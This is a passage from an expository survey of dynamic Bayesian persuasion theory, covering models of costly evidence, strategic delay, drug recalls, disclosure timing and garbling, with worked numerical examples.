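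The theorem implies that a company whose drug already looks good can do worse than in the one-shot theory. At a prior of 0.6, the company's best choice in that theory is to run no trial and accept immediate approval. That is also an equilibrium here. But if both sides expect research to continue until the belief reaches 0.8, the receiver waits for it. The company then wins approval with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%, instead of for certain, and it can't avoid this by staying silent.

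The theory doesn't predict which of these equilibria will occur. Two markets with the same products, costs and preferences could settle on different standards of evidence, and in a third, customers might ignore salespeople altogether.

### When the expectation breaks down

The power of beliefs also depends on whether the receiver knows that the company still has evidence to give. Suppose there is a small chance that the company runs out, and the receiver can't see whether it has. If the company stops just above 0.5, the receiver assumes it has nothing left to show and approves, since waiting would be pointless. Every company therefore stops there. But evidence that stops there isn't worth listening to, so persuasion fails from the start. Che and colleagues find that this happens however small the chance of running out. If the receiver can see when the evidence runs out, the original argument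 still works.

A fixed deadline has the same effect. Just before the deadline, the receiver can no longer respond to a pause by waiting, so a company with a belief above 0.5 can let the time run out. If the deadline is random, there is always a chance of more time, so the persuasion equilibria still exist.

The form of the listening cost can also matter. In Che and colleagues' continuous-time model, a receiver close to the approval threshold faces only a small remaining cost. The result changes if listening takes place in separate meetings, each of which costs the receiver 0.01 however little it learns. At a belief of 0.595, continuing to 0.6 would expose a bad drug less than 1% of the time, for a gain of about 0.008. This is less than the cost of a meeting, so the receiver would rather approve at once. That makes 0.595 the real threshold, and the same reasoning applies to a belief just below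 it. The threshold keeps falling until it reaches 0.5, where listening is worth nothing. Persuasion is still possible if the cost of a meeting is proportional to the information in it.

Persuasion can be easier to sustain when the receiver has a third option, as in Brocas and Carrillo's model, where the committee can postpone its decision. With the payoffs used earlier and a starting belief of 1/2, the committee gets 1 if it postpones at once. If the chair continues until the belief reaches 2/3 or zero, the committee gets 1.125 on average from listening, because it sometimes learns that it should reject the candidate. The committee therefore benefits from listening even though this plan is the best one for the chair, provided that listening takes little enough effort.

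Che and colleagues show that in cases like this, the equilibrium in which nobody listens generally disappears when costs are low. It can survive if the belief starts slightly below the level at which the receiver would choose the middle option, because the sender may then aim only for that level, where the receiver again gains nothing. Che and colleagues expect the same principle to hold with more than two states, so that persuasion can fail completely only if the receiver would gain nothing from the experiment the sender would choose in a hurry.

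### Three ways of experimenting

The company can reach a given approval threshold in several ways, but Che and colleagues show that it needs only three of them while the receiver is listening.

The company can try to rule out bad news, as in the examples so far. Che and colleagues call this confidence building. The belief that the drug is good rises steadily unless proof arrives that the drug is bad, which sends it to zero. A salesperson builds confidence by raising a side effect that most customers don't have to worry about, then checking whether it applies to this one. The company looks only for conclusive bad news because that is the rarest kind of bad news.

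The sender can also seek a breakthrough that would raise the receiver's belief straight to the approval threshold. This is called confidence spending, because the belief falls while no breakthrough arrives. In the sales example, this means promoting a feature that most customers don't need, in the hope that this customer does.

The third way, called confidence preserving, is to do both at once, with half the effort on each. The upward and downward drifts cancel, so the belief stays constant until news arrives and ends the process.

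Ruling out bad news and doing both lead to the same final beliefs with the same probabilities, so the company chooses the faster one. From a belief of $p$ to a threshold of $S$, the average times in years are

$$T_{\text{rule out}} = p\ln\!\left(\frac{S}{1-S}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}\right)+1-\frac pS, \qquad T_{\text{both}} = \frac{2(S-p)}{S(1-p)}.$$

With a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.6, ruling out bad news takes 0.88 years and doing both takes 1.43 years. Ruling out bad news is always faster than doing both if the threshold is below about 0.943.

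Higher thresholds are different, because the absence of bad news takes a long time to make anyone nearly certain. If the belief is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.99, a good drug would have to go 4.2 years without bad news. Averaged over good and bad drugs, ruling out bad news would take 2.9 years and doing both only 2.0. The next table shows the company's best plan for a threshold of 0.99 when approval is worth 1 to it and the burden of listening is small enough for the receiver to stay.

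| Current belief | What the company does | What happens while no news arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.51 | Rules out bad news | The belief rises to 0.51 |
| 0.51 | Does both | The belief stays at 0.51 |
| 0.51 to 0.98 | Seeks a breakthrough | The belief falls to 0.51 |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | Rules out bad news | The belief rises to 0.99 |

A drug with a prior of 0.3 goes through the first two stages. The company first spends up to 0.87 years looking for proof that the drug is bad. If it finds none, it looks for both that proof and the breakthrough until it finds one of them.

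The plan also depends on which side would give up first. With a threshold of 0.6, the receiver gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from approving instead of rejecting when the belief is at the threshold. If approval is worth more than this to the company, the receiver would give up first. The company then avoids running down the belief when it is already low, and no good drugs are lost once the receiver has started to listen. If the belief starts so low that the receiver is about to leave, the company tries for a last-minute breakthrough. It aims only to keep the receiver listening if the belief is just below the level needed for that, and directly for approval if the belief is further below.

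If approval is worth less than 0.2 to the company, the company gives up first. For example, if approval is worth 0.1 and the cost is 0.02, the company gives up when the belief falls to about 0.11. Just above that point, it looks for breakthroughs, even though the belief falls as it looks. It accepts a lower chance of approval to save time, and abandons some good drugs.

The receiver would not choose the company's methods. At a belief of 0.3, the receiver would prefer the company to look for proof that the drug is good. Such proof would arrive at a rate of 0.3 per year and be worth 1 to the receiver, who would therefore listen at any cost up to 0.3. When the company rules out bad news instead, the receiver won't listen at a cost above about 0.174, whatever the approval threshold.

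The 2021 version of the paper also shows how these methods affect the timing of decisions. If the company only rules out bad news, every approval comes after the same length of time, and every rejection comes earlier. If it seeks breakthroughs, approvals are spread out over time and can come immediately. The timing of sales could therefore give some evidence of how a salesperson persuades customers, even without a record of the pitch.

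### Why Henry and Ottaviani find only one equilibrium

Each of Henry and Ottaviani's regimes has a single equilibrium, and persuasion never fails in the way it can here. The type of evidence is the most visible difference between the two models, but it doesn't explain this result, because Che and colleagues still find many equilibria in a version of their model with Henry and Ottaviani's Brownian evidence. As the cost approaches zero, these equilibria cover every approval threshold above the myopic cutoff.

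It does matter whether the receiver can act before the company applies. Under informer authority, the receiver has to wait for the application, so the company can stop at 0.5 without worrying that the receiver will lose patience.

It also matters whether the company can pause its research. In the no-commitment regime it can't, so if the receiver holds out at a belief of 0.5, the company must either produce more evidence or give up on a drug that is close to approval. If the company can pause, it can hold out too. The receiver may then approve at 0.5 because it expects no more evidence, or wait because it expects the research to resume, and either expectation can be correct. The equilibrium that lets McClellan's receiver do without commitment relies on the same possibility.

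The receiver's freedom to stop does not by itself produce many equilibria. *Incentive compatibility in sender-receiver stopping games* (Aradhye, Flesch and colleagues, 2020) studies an adviser who sees a new investment opportunity each period and tells an investor either to take it or to wait. The investor can't see how good the opportunity is and may stop at any time. Both prefer better opportunities, but they may disagree about how much better one is than another.

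For example, suppose there are two periods, quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the adviser's payoff equals the quality. The adviser recommends the first opportunity if its quality is above 0.5, the average quality of the second. An investor whose payoff is the square of the quality would prefer a cutoff of about 0.58, but still does better by following the advice. When the adviser recommends the first opportunity, it is worth 0.58 to the investor on average, while the second is worth 0.33.

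Aradhye and colleagues show that if both sides are patient enough, this is the only equilibrium in which the investor responds to the advice, and it gives the adviser the best possible payoff. With unlimited periods, they prove this for equilibria in which expected future payoffs don't depend on the past. The adviser already has the information and wants broadly the same thing as the investor, so the investor needn't worry that the adviser will stop producing evidence too soon.

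### Regulators, customers and investors

A regulator is closer to Henry and Ottaviani's receiver in that it has little reason to stop listening early. It normally decides on a drug only after the company applies, and the company pays for most of the research, so the regulator gains little by rejecting the drug while trials are still under way.

A drug company can often delay its next trial without abandoning the drug, although it loses time on the market and competitors may catch up. The less it loses by delaying, the less a regulator can rely on holding out for more evidence, and the more the outcome depends on what both sides expect. A published standard could then be useful even if it isn't binding. If it leads the company to expect the regulator to wait for strong evidence, the company has a reason to produce that evidence.

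Che and colleagues' assumptions fit a customer better, since the customer can leave or buy at any moment and the salesperson can stop talking without ending the conversation. They also assume that the customer sees the experiment, arguing that a salesperson's manner reveals the aim of the pitch. But a customer usually can't tell whether the salesperson has run out of arguments, and in their model this uncertainty alone prevents persuasion. Since salespeople do persuade customers, something else must give customers a reason to listen, such as a cheaper version of the product as a third option.

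An investor can also walk away from a pitch at any time, and a founder who wants the money will accept an early offer. But many investors can start with a small stake, so, like the committee that can postpone its decision, they may learn something useful even from a founder who reveals as little as possible.

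## When does a sender gain by delaying information?

In the models so far, evidence arrives slowly because research takes time. But a company may already have results, or be able to get them quickly, and choose when to release them. Suppose it can release any information at any date, free of charge. Delay is then purely strategic, and it can benefit the company because a receiver who expects useful news has a reason to put off its decision.

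A company waiting for approval usually wants a quick decision, but one whose drug is already on sale would rather the regulator delay a recall. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies both cases and applies the second to drug recalls.

### The option value of waiting

Suppose a regulator can recall a drug this year, next year or never. A recall costs 40. If the drug is harmful, the recall prevents harm worth $X$, which depends on how widely doctors prescribe the drug. $X$ is 100 this year and will be either 150 or 50 next year, with equal probability. The regulator values next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's.

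Let $y$ be the belief that the drug is harmful. A recall this year is worth $100y-40$, which is positive if $y$ is above 0.4. The regulator can instead wait and recall the drug only if prescriptions rise, which is worth $0.9\times0.5\times(150y-40)$. The two values are equal when $y$ is about 0.68. Between 0.4 and 0.68, an immediate recall would do more good than harm, but the regulator does better to wait. Waiting has option value because a recall is irreversible and the regulator will know more next year.

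Suppose the belief is 0.75. Without further information, the regulator recalls the drug immediately because this gives a payoff of 35, compared with 32.6 from waiting. The company wants to keep the drug on sale as long as possible, whether or not it is harmful.

The company could promise to reveal the truth next year if prescriptions rise. Waiting would then be worth $0.9\times0.5\times0.75\times110$, or 37.1, to the regulator, because it would recall the drug only if it were harmful and would then gain 110. The regulator therefore waits this year, and the chance of a recall next year is 37.5%.

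But the company won't want to keep this promise. If prescriptions rise, it would rather run a lenient test, like the one-shot sender's best trial, which keeps the drug on sale 34% of the time instead of 25%. Such a test doesn't benefit the regulator, so a regulator that expects a lenient test will act this year as if no information were coming.

The company then has to persuade the regulator immediately. It runs a test that either proves the drug harmful or, 77% of the time, lowers the belief to 0.68, where the regulator is just willing to wait. Next year, if prescriptions rise, the company has to run another test. The total chance of a recall is 44%, and about half of that comes in the first year. The company loses both time and sales because it cannot commit.

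### When the promise is credible

In Orlov and colleagues' full model, $X$ moves continuously and there is no last date. Without other information, the regulator recalls the drug when the expected harm prevented, $yX$, reaches a fixed multiple of the cost of recall, $I$:

$$yX=\frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,I.$$

The number $\beta$ is greater than 1 and depends on the discount rate and on how $X$ moves. If $X$ has no trend, its volatility is 30% a year, and the discount rate is 9%, then $\beta=2$, and the regulator waits until the expected benefit is twice the cost.

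We set the regulator's cost to 1 and the belief that the drug is harmful to 0.5. On its own, the regulator recalls the drug when $X$ reaches 4. A company that can commit says nothing until $X$ reaches about 6.8, which is as long as the regulator will wait for the truth, and then reveals everything.

Without commitment, the result depends on how much the company and the regulator disagree. The company's cost of a recall is higher than the regulator's, but at some point it would choose to withdraw a drug it knew to be harmful. If its cost is 3, it would do so at $X=6$. The regulator is willing to wait until then and knows the company will want to disclose then, so commitment makes no difference.

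If the company's cost is 5, it would withdraw a harmful drug only at $X=10$, which is too late for the regulator. The company stays silent until $X$ reaches 4 and then releases just enough information to prevent a recall. Each time $X$ reaches a new high, there is a small chance that the company proves the drug harmful and the regulator recalls it. Otherwise, the regulator's belief that the drug is harmful falls slightly. By the time $X$ reaches 5.6, the regulator has recalled about 44% of harmful drugs. For a drug still on the market, its belief is down to 0.36, and it is willing to wait until $X=10$ to learn whether the drug is harmful.

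Orlov and colleagues call this gradual release pipetting. It gives the regulator the same payoff as if the company had released no information. They suggest that a long series of inconclusive tests could therefore be a warning sign.

The model also predicts two kinds of recall. A company whose drug seems fairly safe eventually tests it thoroughly and withdraws it voluntarily if the result is bad. If the drug seems dangerous, the regulator may recall it against the company's wishes. Orlov and colleagues add that a company could commit to future trials by outsourcing them to a contract research organization, and they predict that outsourced trials will come later and be more informative than in-house ones. Their evidence for the recall pattern is anecdotal, so both that pattern and the difference between outsourced and in-house trials remain predictions.

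### A sender who wants action now

Controlling information can hurt a sender who wants the receiver to act sooner. For example, a product manager may want to launch a product earlier than the firm's head does. If the head is almost ready to launch, the manager is tempted to release some information to tip the decision. The head expects this and waits for it, so the manager has to release the information even sooner.

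Orlov and colleagues show that there is an equilibrium in which the manager reveals everything immediately. The head credibly refuses to act on partial information because she expects the rest in the next instant. The manager can end up worse off than if disclosure had been impossible, since the head might then have launched at once.

If the manager could commit, they could send one partly informative message and then stay silent. This message is the one-shot solution if a bad product is worthless and the manager always wants to launch. The manager needs to commit to silence, unlike the drug company in the recall example, which needed to commit to disclosure.

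Delaying news can speed up decisions when the news comes from other people's choices. In *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, Knoepfle and Salmi (2024) consider people who put off investing in a new technology because they hope to learn from those who invest first. If everyone waits, nobody learns anything. To maximise welfare, a designer discloses bad news at once and delays good news, which makes waiting less attractive.

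### Timing the news itself

In the cases so far, the receiver waits because they expect more information later. A sender can also gain from delay when the receiver ignores the future, if what the sender observes changes over time. In *Beeps*, Ely (2017) studies a sender who privately observes a random process and sends messages about it to influence the receiver's actions.

In one of Ely's examples, a worker stops to check email when the chance that a new message is waiting exceeds a threshold. The sender controls the computer's beep and wants the worker to keep working. Suppose the threshold is 50% and emails arrive at random, one an hour on average.

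| Beep policy | Average time before the worker checks |
|---|---|
| No beep | 42 minutes |
| Beep for every email at once | 60 minutes |
| Beep at once for a random 79% of emails | 70 minutes |
| Beep for every email, 42 minutes late | 102 minutes |

If emails never trigger a beep, the worker's suspicion that one has arrived reaches 50% after 42 minutes. An immediate beep removes the suspicion, because the worker knows there is no email until it sounds, but the worker then stops as soon as an email arrives. Ely calculates the working time when only a random share of emails trigger a beep, and the best share in this example is 79%.

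Delaying the beep by 42 minutes does better still. Silence then means only that no email had arrived by 42 minutes ago. The chance that one has arrived since is 50%, so the worker keeps working. On average, the worker stays on the job for the hour before an email arrives and for another 42 minutes after it. No policy can do better, because from the 42nd minute the delayed beep holds the worker's suspicion that an email has arrived at 50%, the highest level at which the worker will continue.

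The worker in this example responds only to the current belief, so promises don't affect what the worker does. Orlov and colleagues point out that long-term commitment therefore has essentially no value in Ely's setting, but can be very valuable in theirs.

### Outside news and deadlines

A sender who wants approval may also gain by waiting if the receiver has another source of information. *Dynamic Persuasion with Outside Information* (Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier, 2021) studies this case when the receiver has a deadline and neither side can commit. According to Orlov and colleagues, the main finding is that the receiver becomes willing to act on weaker evidence as the deadline approaches, so the sender may gain by delaying persuasion.

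In the original drug example, the prior is 0.3. Suppose an independent study will reveal the truth before the deadline with probability 0.25, and waiting for it reduces the receiver's payoff by 0.05. At a belief of 0.5, the receiver would rather wait, since the study might prevent a mistaken approval. The receiver approves immediately only at a belief of 0.8 or more, so a company that runs its trial now wins approval with probability 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%.

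If the company waits until the study is over, the receiver has no reason to keep waiting and approves once its belief that the drug is good reaches 0.5. The study reveals the truth with probability 0.25, and the drug then wins approval with probability 0.3. Otherwise, the company can run the one-shot trial and win approval with probability 0.6, so its overall chance is 0.525. The company gains by waiting, despite the risk that the study exposes a bad drug, because it faces a much lower standard afterward.

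### A general method

In all these examples, the receiver decides when to stop waiting and what to do then. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) solves such problems in general, and a June 2026 version develops the method further. The sender can release any information at any date, and we assume for now that it can commit to its whole plan.

The sender can choose from a huge number of plans, because each message can depend on all earlier ones. Koh and colleagues simplify the problem by showing that the sender needs only messages that tell the receiver to stop and which action to take. Until then, the sender says only "continue", because any other news could only help the receiver find a good moment to stop early.

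The sender therefore only has to choose how often the receiver stops at each combination of belief $p$ and time $\tau$. Let $V(p,t)$ and $U(p,t)$ be the sender's and receiver's payoffs if the receiver stops at time $t$ with belief $p$. The sender maximises the average of $V$ subject to two conditions. The final beliefs must average to the prior, as in the one-shot theory, and at every date $t$ the receiver must prefer to continue:

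$$E[U(p,\tau)\mid \tau>t]\ \ge\ U(\hat p_t,t).$$

Here $\hat p_t$ is the receiver's belief at $t$ if it has only been told to continue. The left side is what the receiver expects from waiting, and the right side is what it would get by acting now.

Each of these constraints has a price, which measures how much the sender would gain if that constraint were slightly looser. Let $\Lambda(t)$ be the sum of the prices for all dates before $t$. The full value to the sender of an outcome $(p,t)$ is then

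$$\ell(p,t)=V(p,t)+\Lambda(t)\,U(p,t)-\int_{s<t}L_s(p)\,d\Lambda(s),$$

where $L_s$ is the straight line that touches the receiver's payoff curve at the belief $\hat p_s$. The first term is the sender's direct payoff. The second is the value of giving the receiver something to wait for. The third is a cost, because an outcome that occurs later also affects what the receiver believes, and could get by leaving, at every earlier date.

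One-shot concavification uses a single payoff curve, but here each date has its own. A plan is optimal if one straight line lies on or above all the curves and touches them only at the outcomes the sender uses. If the constraint multipliers are zero and time doesn't matter, this reduces to the one-shot method.

### How long should the trial last?

Koh and colleagues return to the example of the prosecutor and the jury. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the jury gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. We assume each month of the trial lowers the jury's payoff by 0.1. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction, plus 0.2 for each month of publicity before it. The prosecutor gets 0 from an acquittal, however long the trial lasts.

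The prosecutor's best plan starts with the one-shot solution, which is to clear 40 of every 100 defendants immediately. This raises the jury's belief that each remaining defendant is guilty to 0.5. Clearing them slowly wouldn't help the prosecutor, because the jury would acquit at any lower belief and so wouldn't be willing to wait.

When the jury's belief in guilt is above 0.5, it would convict, so proof of innocence raises its payoff by 1 by preventing a wrongful conviction. To make a month's wait worth 0.1 to the jury, the prosecutor has to search for alibis at a pace that clears the defendant with probability 0.1 a month. If no alibi turns up, the jury's belief in guilt grows by a factor of $e^{0.1}$ each month.

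The method tells us when to stop. In this case $\Lambda(t)=1.21\,e^{0.1t}$, and the optimality condition for convictions reduces to

$$1+0.2\,t\ \le\ 1.21\,e^{0.1t}.$$

The left side is the prosecutor's payoff from a conviction after $t$ months, and the right side is the cost of keeping the jury that long. They are equal only at five months, when the belief has reached 0.82 and the jury convicts. The table shows how the plan changes with the value of publicity.

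| Value of a month's publicity | Belief at conviction | Months before conviction | Convicted, of 100 | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 or less | 0.50 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.15 | 0.70 | 3.3 | 43 | 13 |
| 0.20 | 0.82 | 5.0 | 36 | 6 |
| 0.30 | 0.97 | 6.7 | 31 | 1 |
| 0.33 or more | 1.00 | 6.9 | 30 | 0 |

A prosecutor who wants a longer trial has to convict fewer innocent people, because the jury will wait only for a better verdict. At a publicity value of 0.20, the prosecutor's payoff is 0.73, compared with 0.60 from an immediate verdict. The jury gains nothing, because its waiting costs exactly offset the benefit of the better verdict. Koh and colleagues prove more generally that a sender who always prefers more delay leaves the receiver with no surplus.

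The prosecutor chooses what evidence to look for based on which verdict should come late. This prosecutor wants late convictions and so looks for alibis, which end the trial early in acquittal. A prosecutor who wanted early convictions would look for fingerprints, which end the trial early in conviction.

With many possible states instead of two, the sender also has to decide which ones to reveal first. In the 2026 version, a central bank wants to slow investment in a boom and speed it up in a slump. Its best policy is to reveal moderate conditions early and extreme ones late, so that continued silence comes to mean conditions are either very good or very bad. Koh and colleagues compare this with the Federal Reserve's decision to withhold its economic projections in March 2020. The resemblance is loose, since the Fed may not have known what to forecast.

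### Does the sender like timing risk?

Two plans can have the same average delay even if one ends on a fixed date and the other at a random time. Which plan is better for the sender depends on its attitude to timing risk. *Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2022), on which the general method builds, isolates this question with a sender who cares only about how long the receiver waits, such as a platform that sells advertising.

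Suppose the receiver's belief is 0.5, a correct decision is worth 1, and each month of waiting lowers the receiver's payoff by 0.1. Learning the truth would raise the chance of a correct decision from 0.5 to 1, so the receiver will accept an average wait of up to five months for it.

A sender who likes timing risk gains more from each extra month of attention than from the one before. This sender does best to reveal the truth at random, with a constant chance of about 20% a month, so the wait could last a day or a year. A sender who dislikes timing risk gains less from each extra month than from the one before, and prefers to reveal everything after exactly five months. If the value of each extra month rises at first and then falls, as marketing studies often find for advertising, the best plan combines the two approaches.

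The random plan needs only direct recommendations. While the receiver hears nothing, its belief stays at 0.5, and it is always just willing to keep waiting. The fixed date is harder to sustain because, after three months, the receiver has only two months left to wait but would wait five more, so the sender is tempted to postpone the date.

Releasing some inconclusive evidence early removes this temptation, because the sender can then no longer prolong the wait. Suppose that by the third month, the sender has released evidence that moves the receiver's belief to either 0.2 or 0.8. Learning the truth would now improve the receiver's decision by only 0.2, which is just enough to justify two months of waiting, so the receiver would leave if the sender tried to postpone the date.

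Koh and colleagues generalise this contrast. They use "suspense" to mean the gradual release of inconclusive news, and find that a sender who likes timing risk never uses it, while one who dislikes timing risk must use it.

### When commitment is unnecessary

The same device works beyond this example. Koh and colleagues prove that, whatever the two sides' preferences, the sender has an optimal plan that it would never want to change later. If the receiver is always only just willing to continue, as in the prosecutor's trial after the first day, direct recommendations are already such a plan. Any change that helped the sender would have to leave the receiver no worse off, so the sender would have included it from the start. If the receiver is more than willing to continue, the sender releases more information during the wait until the receiver is only just willing.

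This works because a sender can't take back information once the receiver has it, whereas an employer can cancel a promised bonus.

The result holds only if the sender can commit to its next piece of news before the receiver decides whether to wait for it. In the two-year recall example, that news is all the company promises, so being able to commit to it would remove the company's problem. The 2024 version proves the result exactly for a finite number of dates. In continuous time, it shows that the sender can come as close as it likes to a plan it would never want to change.

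The result also doesn't cover Orlov and colleagues' case, where the sender lacks commitment and public conditions keep changing. Their drug company can't use early disclosure to commit itself without a downside, because releasing evidence of harm when the regulator is close to a recall leads to an immediate recall.

Finally, the sender must be able to release decisive evidence whenever it likes. In *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2026), the receiver can absorb only a limited amount of information at a time, and the sender still does as well as with full commitment by sending rare but decisive signals. But when evidence takes time to produce and neither side can commit, as in Che and colleagues' model, the sender's best outcome is only one of many equilibria. A company waiting for trial results also can't reveal the truth on a chosen date. It can only withhold the results it already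 has or add noise to them, and Urgun and Whitmeyer examine whether doing so is ever worthwhile.

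## Does it pay to blur the evidence, or only to choose when to stop?

Under informer authority, the company publishes every result as it arrives and influences the receiver only by choosing when to apply. The question is whether it would do better with more control over its data, so that it could add noise to its figures, publish only rough summaries, or say nothing until the trial ends. Economists call these practices garbling.

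In the September 2026 version of their paper, Urgun and Whitmeyer show that, under certain conditions, a company gains nothing by blurring the evidence. In their model, the company watches evidence arrive as a Brownian motion, but the receiver sees only the company's reports. The company commits to a reporting rule and chooses when to stop. The receiver then approves if its belief has reached a cutoff. Delay is costly, and each month costs at least as much as the one before, so the total cost is convex in time.

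### Blurred evidence takes longer

The chance of approval depends only on the receiver's final beliefs, so we can compare policies that lead to the same final beliefs and ask which is cheapest. The earlier formula for expected research time assumed full transparency, which means that the receiver sees all the evidence as it arrives. With garbling, the same expression becomes a lower bound:

$$E[\tau]\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\kappa^2}\bigl(E[\Psi(\hat p_\tau)]-\Psi(p_0)\bigr),$$

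where $\hat p_\tau$ is the receiver's belief when the company stops. The right-hand side measures how well the public record separates good drugs from bad ones. A report can't contain more information about the drug than the data behind it, so a garbled record needs at least as much data to be equally informative.

In the drug example, a company that stops when the belief reaches 0.10 or 0.5 needs 1.08 years on average. If it adds independent noise with three times the variance of the trial's own noise, the signal-to-noise ratio halves, and research takes four times as long, or 4.3 years, for the same 50% chance of approval.

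If every month costs the same, only the average time matters, so full transparency is at least as good as any other reporting rule. This holds without further conditions.

### Rising costs make timing risky

If later months cost more than earlier ones, the expected cost also depends on the spread of possible durations. Suppose $t$ years of research cost $0.1t^2$. A trial that always takes two years costs 0.4, while one that is equally likely to take one year or three costs 0.5 on average.

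A transparent company can reduce this risk through its choice of stopping rule. Suppose it wants to end at a belief of 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1. It could toss a coin when the belief first falls to 0.2 and stop if the coin lands heads. Or it could ignore 0.2 until a set date, then stop the first time the belief is at 0.2. If it picks the date so that a third of trials end at 0.2, as they do with the coin, the chances of ending at 0.5 and 0.1 also match. Trials last 0.76 years on average under both rules. But the coin ends some trials almost immediately and lets others run on, whereas the date rule stops at 0.2 only to cut long trials short.

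The date rule is an example of a Root rule, a construction that the mathematician David Root published in 1969. A Root rule assigns a date to each belief and stops the trial if that belief is held on or after its date. Among all transparent rules that lead to the same final beliefs, a Root rule has the least risky duration. Urgun and Whitmeyer prove that for every garbled policy that meets one further condition, some Root rule gives the same final beliefs at no greater expected cost. The company can therefore publish everything and persuade only by choosing when to stop. Its chance of approval falls if delay becomes more expensive and rises if the evidence becomes more informative.

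### The disclosure clock

The further condition limits how fast the receiver can learn. It uses a disclosure clock, which shows how long an open trial, where everyone sees each result at once, would have to run for its observers to reach the receiver's current belief. Silence stops the clock, noise slows it, and releasing stored data makes it jump forward. The condition is that the time on the clock never exceeds the time that has actually passed.

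A company that says nothing for six months and then hands over its full record meets this condition, because the clock jumps from zero to six months. Releasing data in monthly batches or adding noise also meets it. But a summary that mixes strong and weak records can violate it.

Urgun and Whitmeyer construct a case in which such a summary beats every transparent policy. A simpler version of their case works in the drug example. Suppose research is free for a year and then becomes so expensive that the company has to stop. As before, the prior is 0.3, the cutoff is 0.5 and $\kappa=1$ per year. The table compares three policies for 100 drugs.

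| What the receiver sees | Drugs approved | Good | Bad | Receiver's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every result as it arrives | 34 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Nothing for a year, then the full record | 17 | 11 | 6 | +5 |
| Nothing for a year, then "pass" or "fail" | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

With open results, the company applies as soon as the belief reaches 0.5, but for 66 drugs this doesn't happen within the year. With a pass-or-fail announcement, the company can pass every drug for which its own year-end belief is at least 0.31. The belief is well above 0.5 for some of these drugs and averages exactly 0.5 across all of them, so the receiver approves them all. If the receiver saw the full record, it would reject the drugs below 0.5.

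A failure lowers the receiver's belief to 0.17. An open trial that ran until the belief reached 0.17 or 0.5 would take only 0.61 years on average, but some trials would last much longer than a year. Matching the announcement would therefore sometimes require more time on the disclosure clock than has actually passed, so the condition excludes this policy.

Given these durations, which option is better depends on the form of the delay cost. If each month of delay has the same cost, the open trial is better because it takes 0.61 years rather than one, but if there is a deadline after a year, the announcement is better because it is never late.

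In Urgun and Whitmeyer's version, the company reveals its one-word summary through a rapid stream of noisy reports after the first year. They regard such rapid release as pathological. The noisy stream is artificial, but a company announcing only whether its trial succeeded is not strange. The condition is therefore a real restriction when little time is left.

A receiver could rule out such summaries by insisting on the full record. In this example it wouldn't benefit, because the company would switch to open results and apply at 0.5, which also gives the receiver a payoff of zero. But there would be six fewer approvals, three good and three bad.

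### When the receiver can also stop

Urgun and Whitmeyer extend their result to a receiver who has a listening cost and can decide at any time, while the company stays committed to its reporting policy. The extension requires a stricter clock condition, under which the company may pause its reports but can't make up for the pause later by releasing information faster than an open trial would produce it.

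Under this condition, any garbled policy can be replaced by a transparent one that leads to the same final beliefs, on average no later. Under the transparent policy, the company reveals everything up to a chosen moment, announces that it has finished and reveals nothing more. The receiver is willing to listen until that moment and avoids the listening cost for any time saved. The company's expected delay cost doesn't rise.

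The stricter condition is needed because withholding results can keep the receiver from acting too soon. If the company stores six months of results, the receiver can't act on the first three months alone. With open reporting, the receiver might act on those months before seeing later evidence that the company wanted it to see. The company in Orlov and colleagues' recall example gains from delaying disclosure, but it wants a late decision, whereas the company here wants an early one.

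### A sender that can't store evidence

In *Slow persuasion*, Escudé and Sinander (2023) study a sender that can slow down or stop the flow of public evidence but can't save any for later. The evidence is free, but the speed at which it can arrive is limited. The receiver acts continuously, like a hospital that can start or stop using a drug on any day, instead of making one final decision. Both sides discount the future.

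They find that the sender never gains by slowing the evidence down. If more evidence would help the sender, it wants that evidence at full speed, and otherwise it wants none. Its only real choice is therefore when to stop, as in Urgun and Whitmeyer's result. The limit on how fast evidence can arrive still affects how much the receiver eventually learns.

In their main example, using a good drug brings each side a benefit of 3, and using a bad one brings none. Using either costs the sender 1 and the hospital 2. The hospital therefore uses the drug if its belief that the drug is good is at least 2/3. When the belief first reaches 2/3, the sender can stop and get an expected payoff of 1 per year indefinitely. If both sides knew the truth, the sender would get a higher average payoff of 4/3, because the hospital would use only good drugs. But while the evidence accumulates, the belief may fall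 below 2/3, and the hospital would then stop using the drug.

The sender accepts this risk and continues until the truth is clear if evidence arrives quickly, but stops at 2/3 if it arrives slowly. In the example with $\kappa=1$ per year, a sender with a discount rate below about 22% a year is patient enough to continue, while one with a higher rate stops at 2/3. The sender faces this choice because it cares about quality. If it only wanted the hospital to use the drug, it would stop at 2/3 however fast the evidence came.

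Slow evidence can also leave the truth unknown when both sides want the same thing but start with different beliefs. Suppose both would use the drug at a belief of 1/3 or more, but the sender starts at 1/2 and the hospital at 1/5. When the hospital's belief reaches 1/3, the sender's is 2/3. If evidence is slow, the sender stops there, because more evidence might change the hospital's mind again. In the one-shot theory, the sender would reveal everything, because both sides would agree on what to do once they knew the truth. Escudé and Sinander also show that the sender does worse the further apart the two starting beliefs are.

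### A sender that learns in private

Withholding evidence becomes more attractive if the sender can accumulate it privately. *Persuading while Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) studies a sender who receives one free private signal per period and commits to a rule for disclosing what it has learned. In the motivating example, a government wants people to take a new vaccine as early as possible, but people will take it only if they are confident enough that it is highly effective.

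In a two-period example, the prior is 0.5 and the receiver adopts if its belief is at least 0.72. The first signal is right 75% of the time and the second 80%. If both signals are public, the sender does best to stop after a favorable first signal, which raises the belief to 0.75. This strategy wins adoption half the time.

With private signals, the sender can also recommend adoption in a few of the unfavorable cases. This lowers the average belief after a recommendation to exactly 0.72 and raises the chance of adoption to 53%. Arieli and colleagues call this policy greedy because it maximizes the chance of adoption in the current period. But it leaves no chance of adoption in the second period, since even a favorable second signal can't make up for an unfavorable first one.

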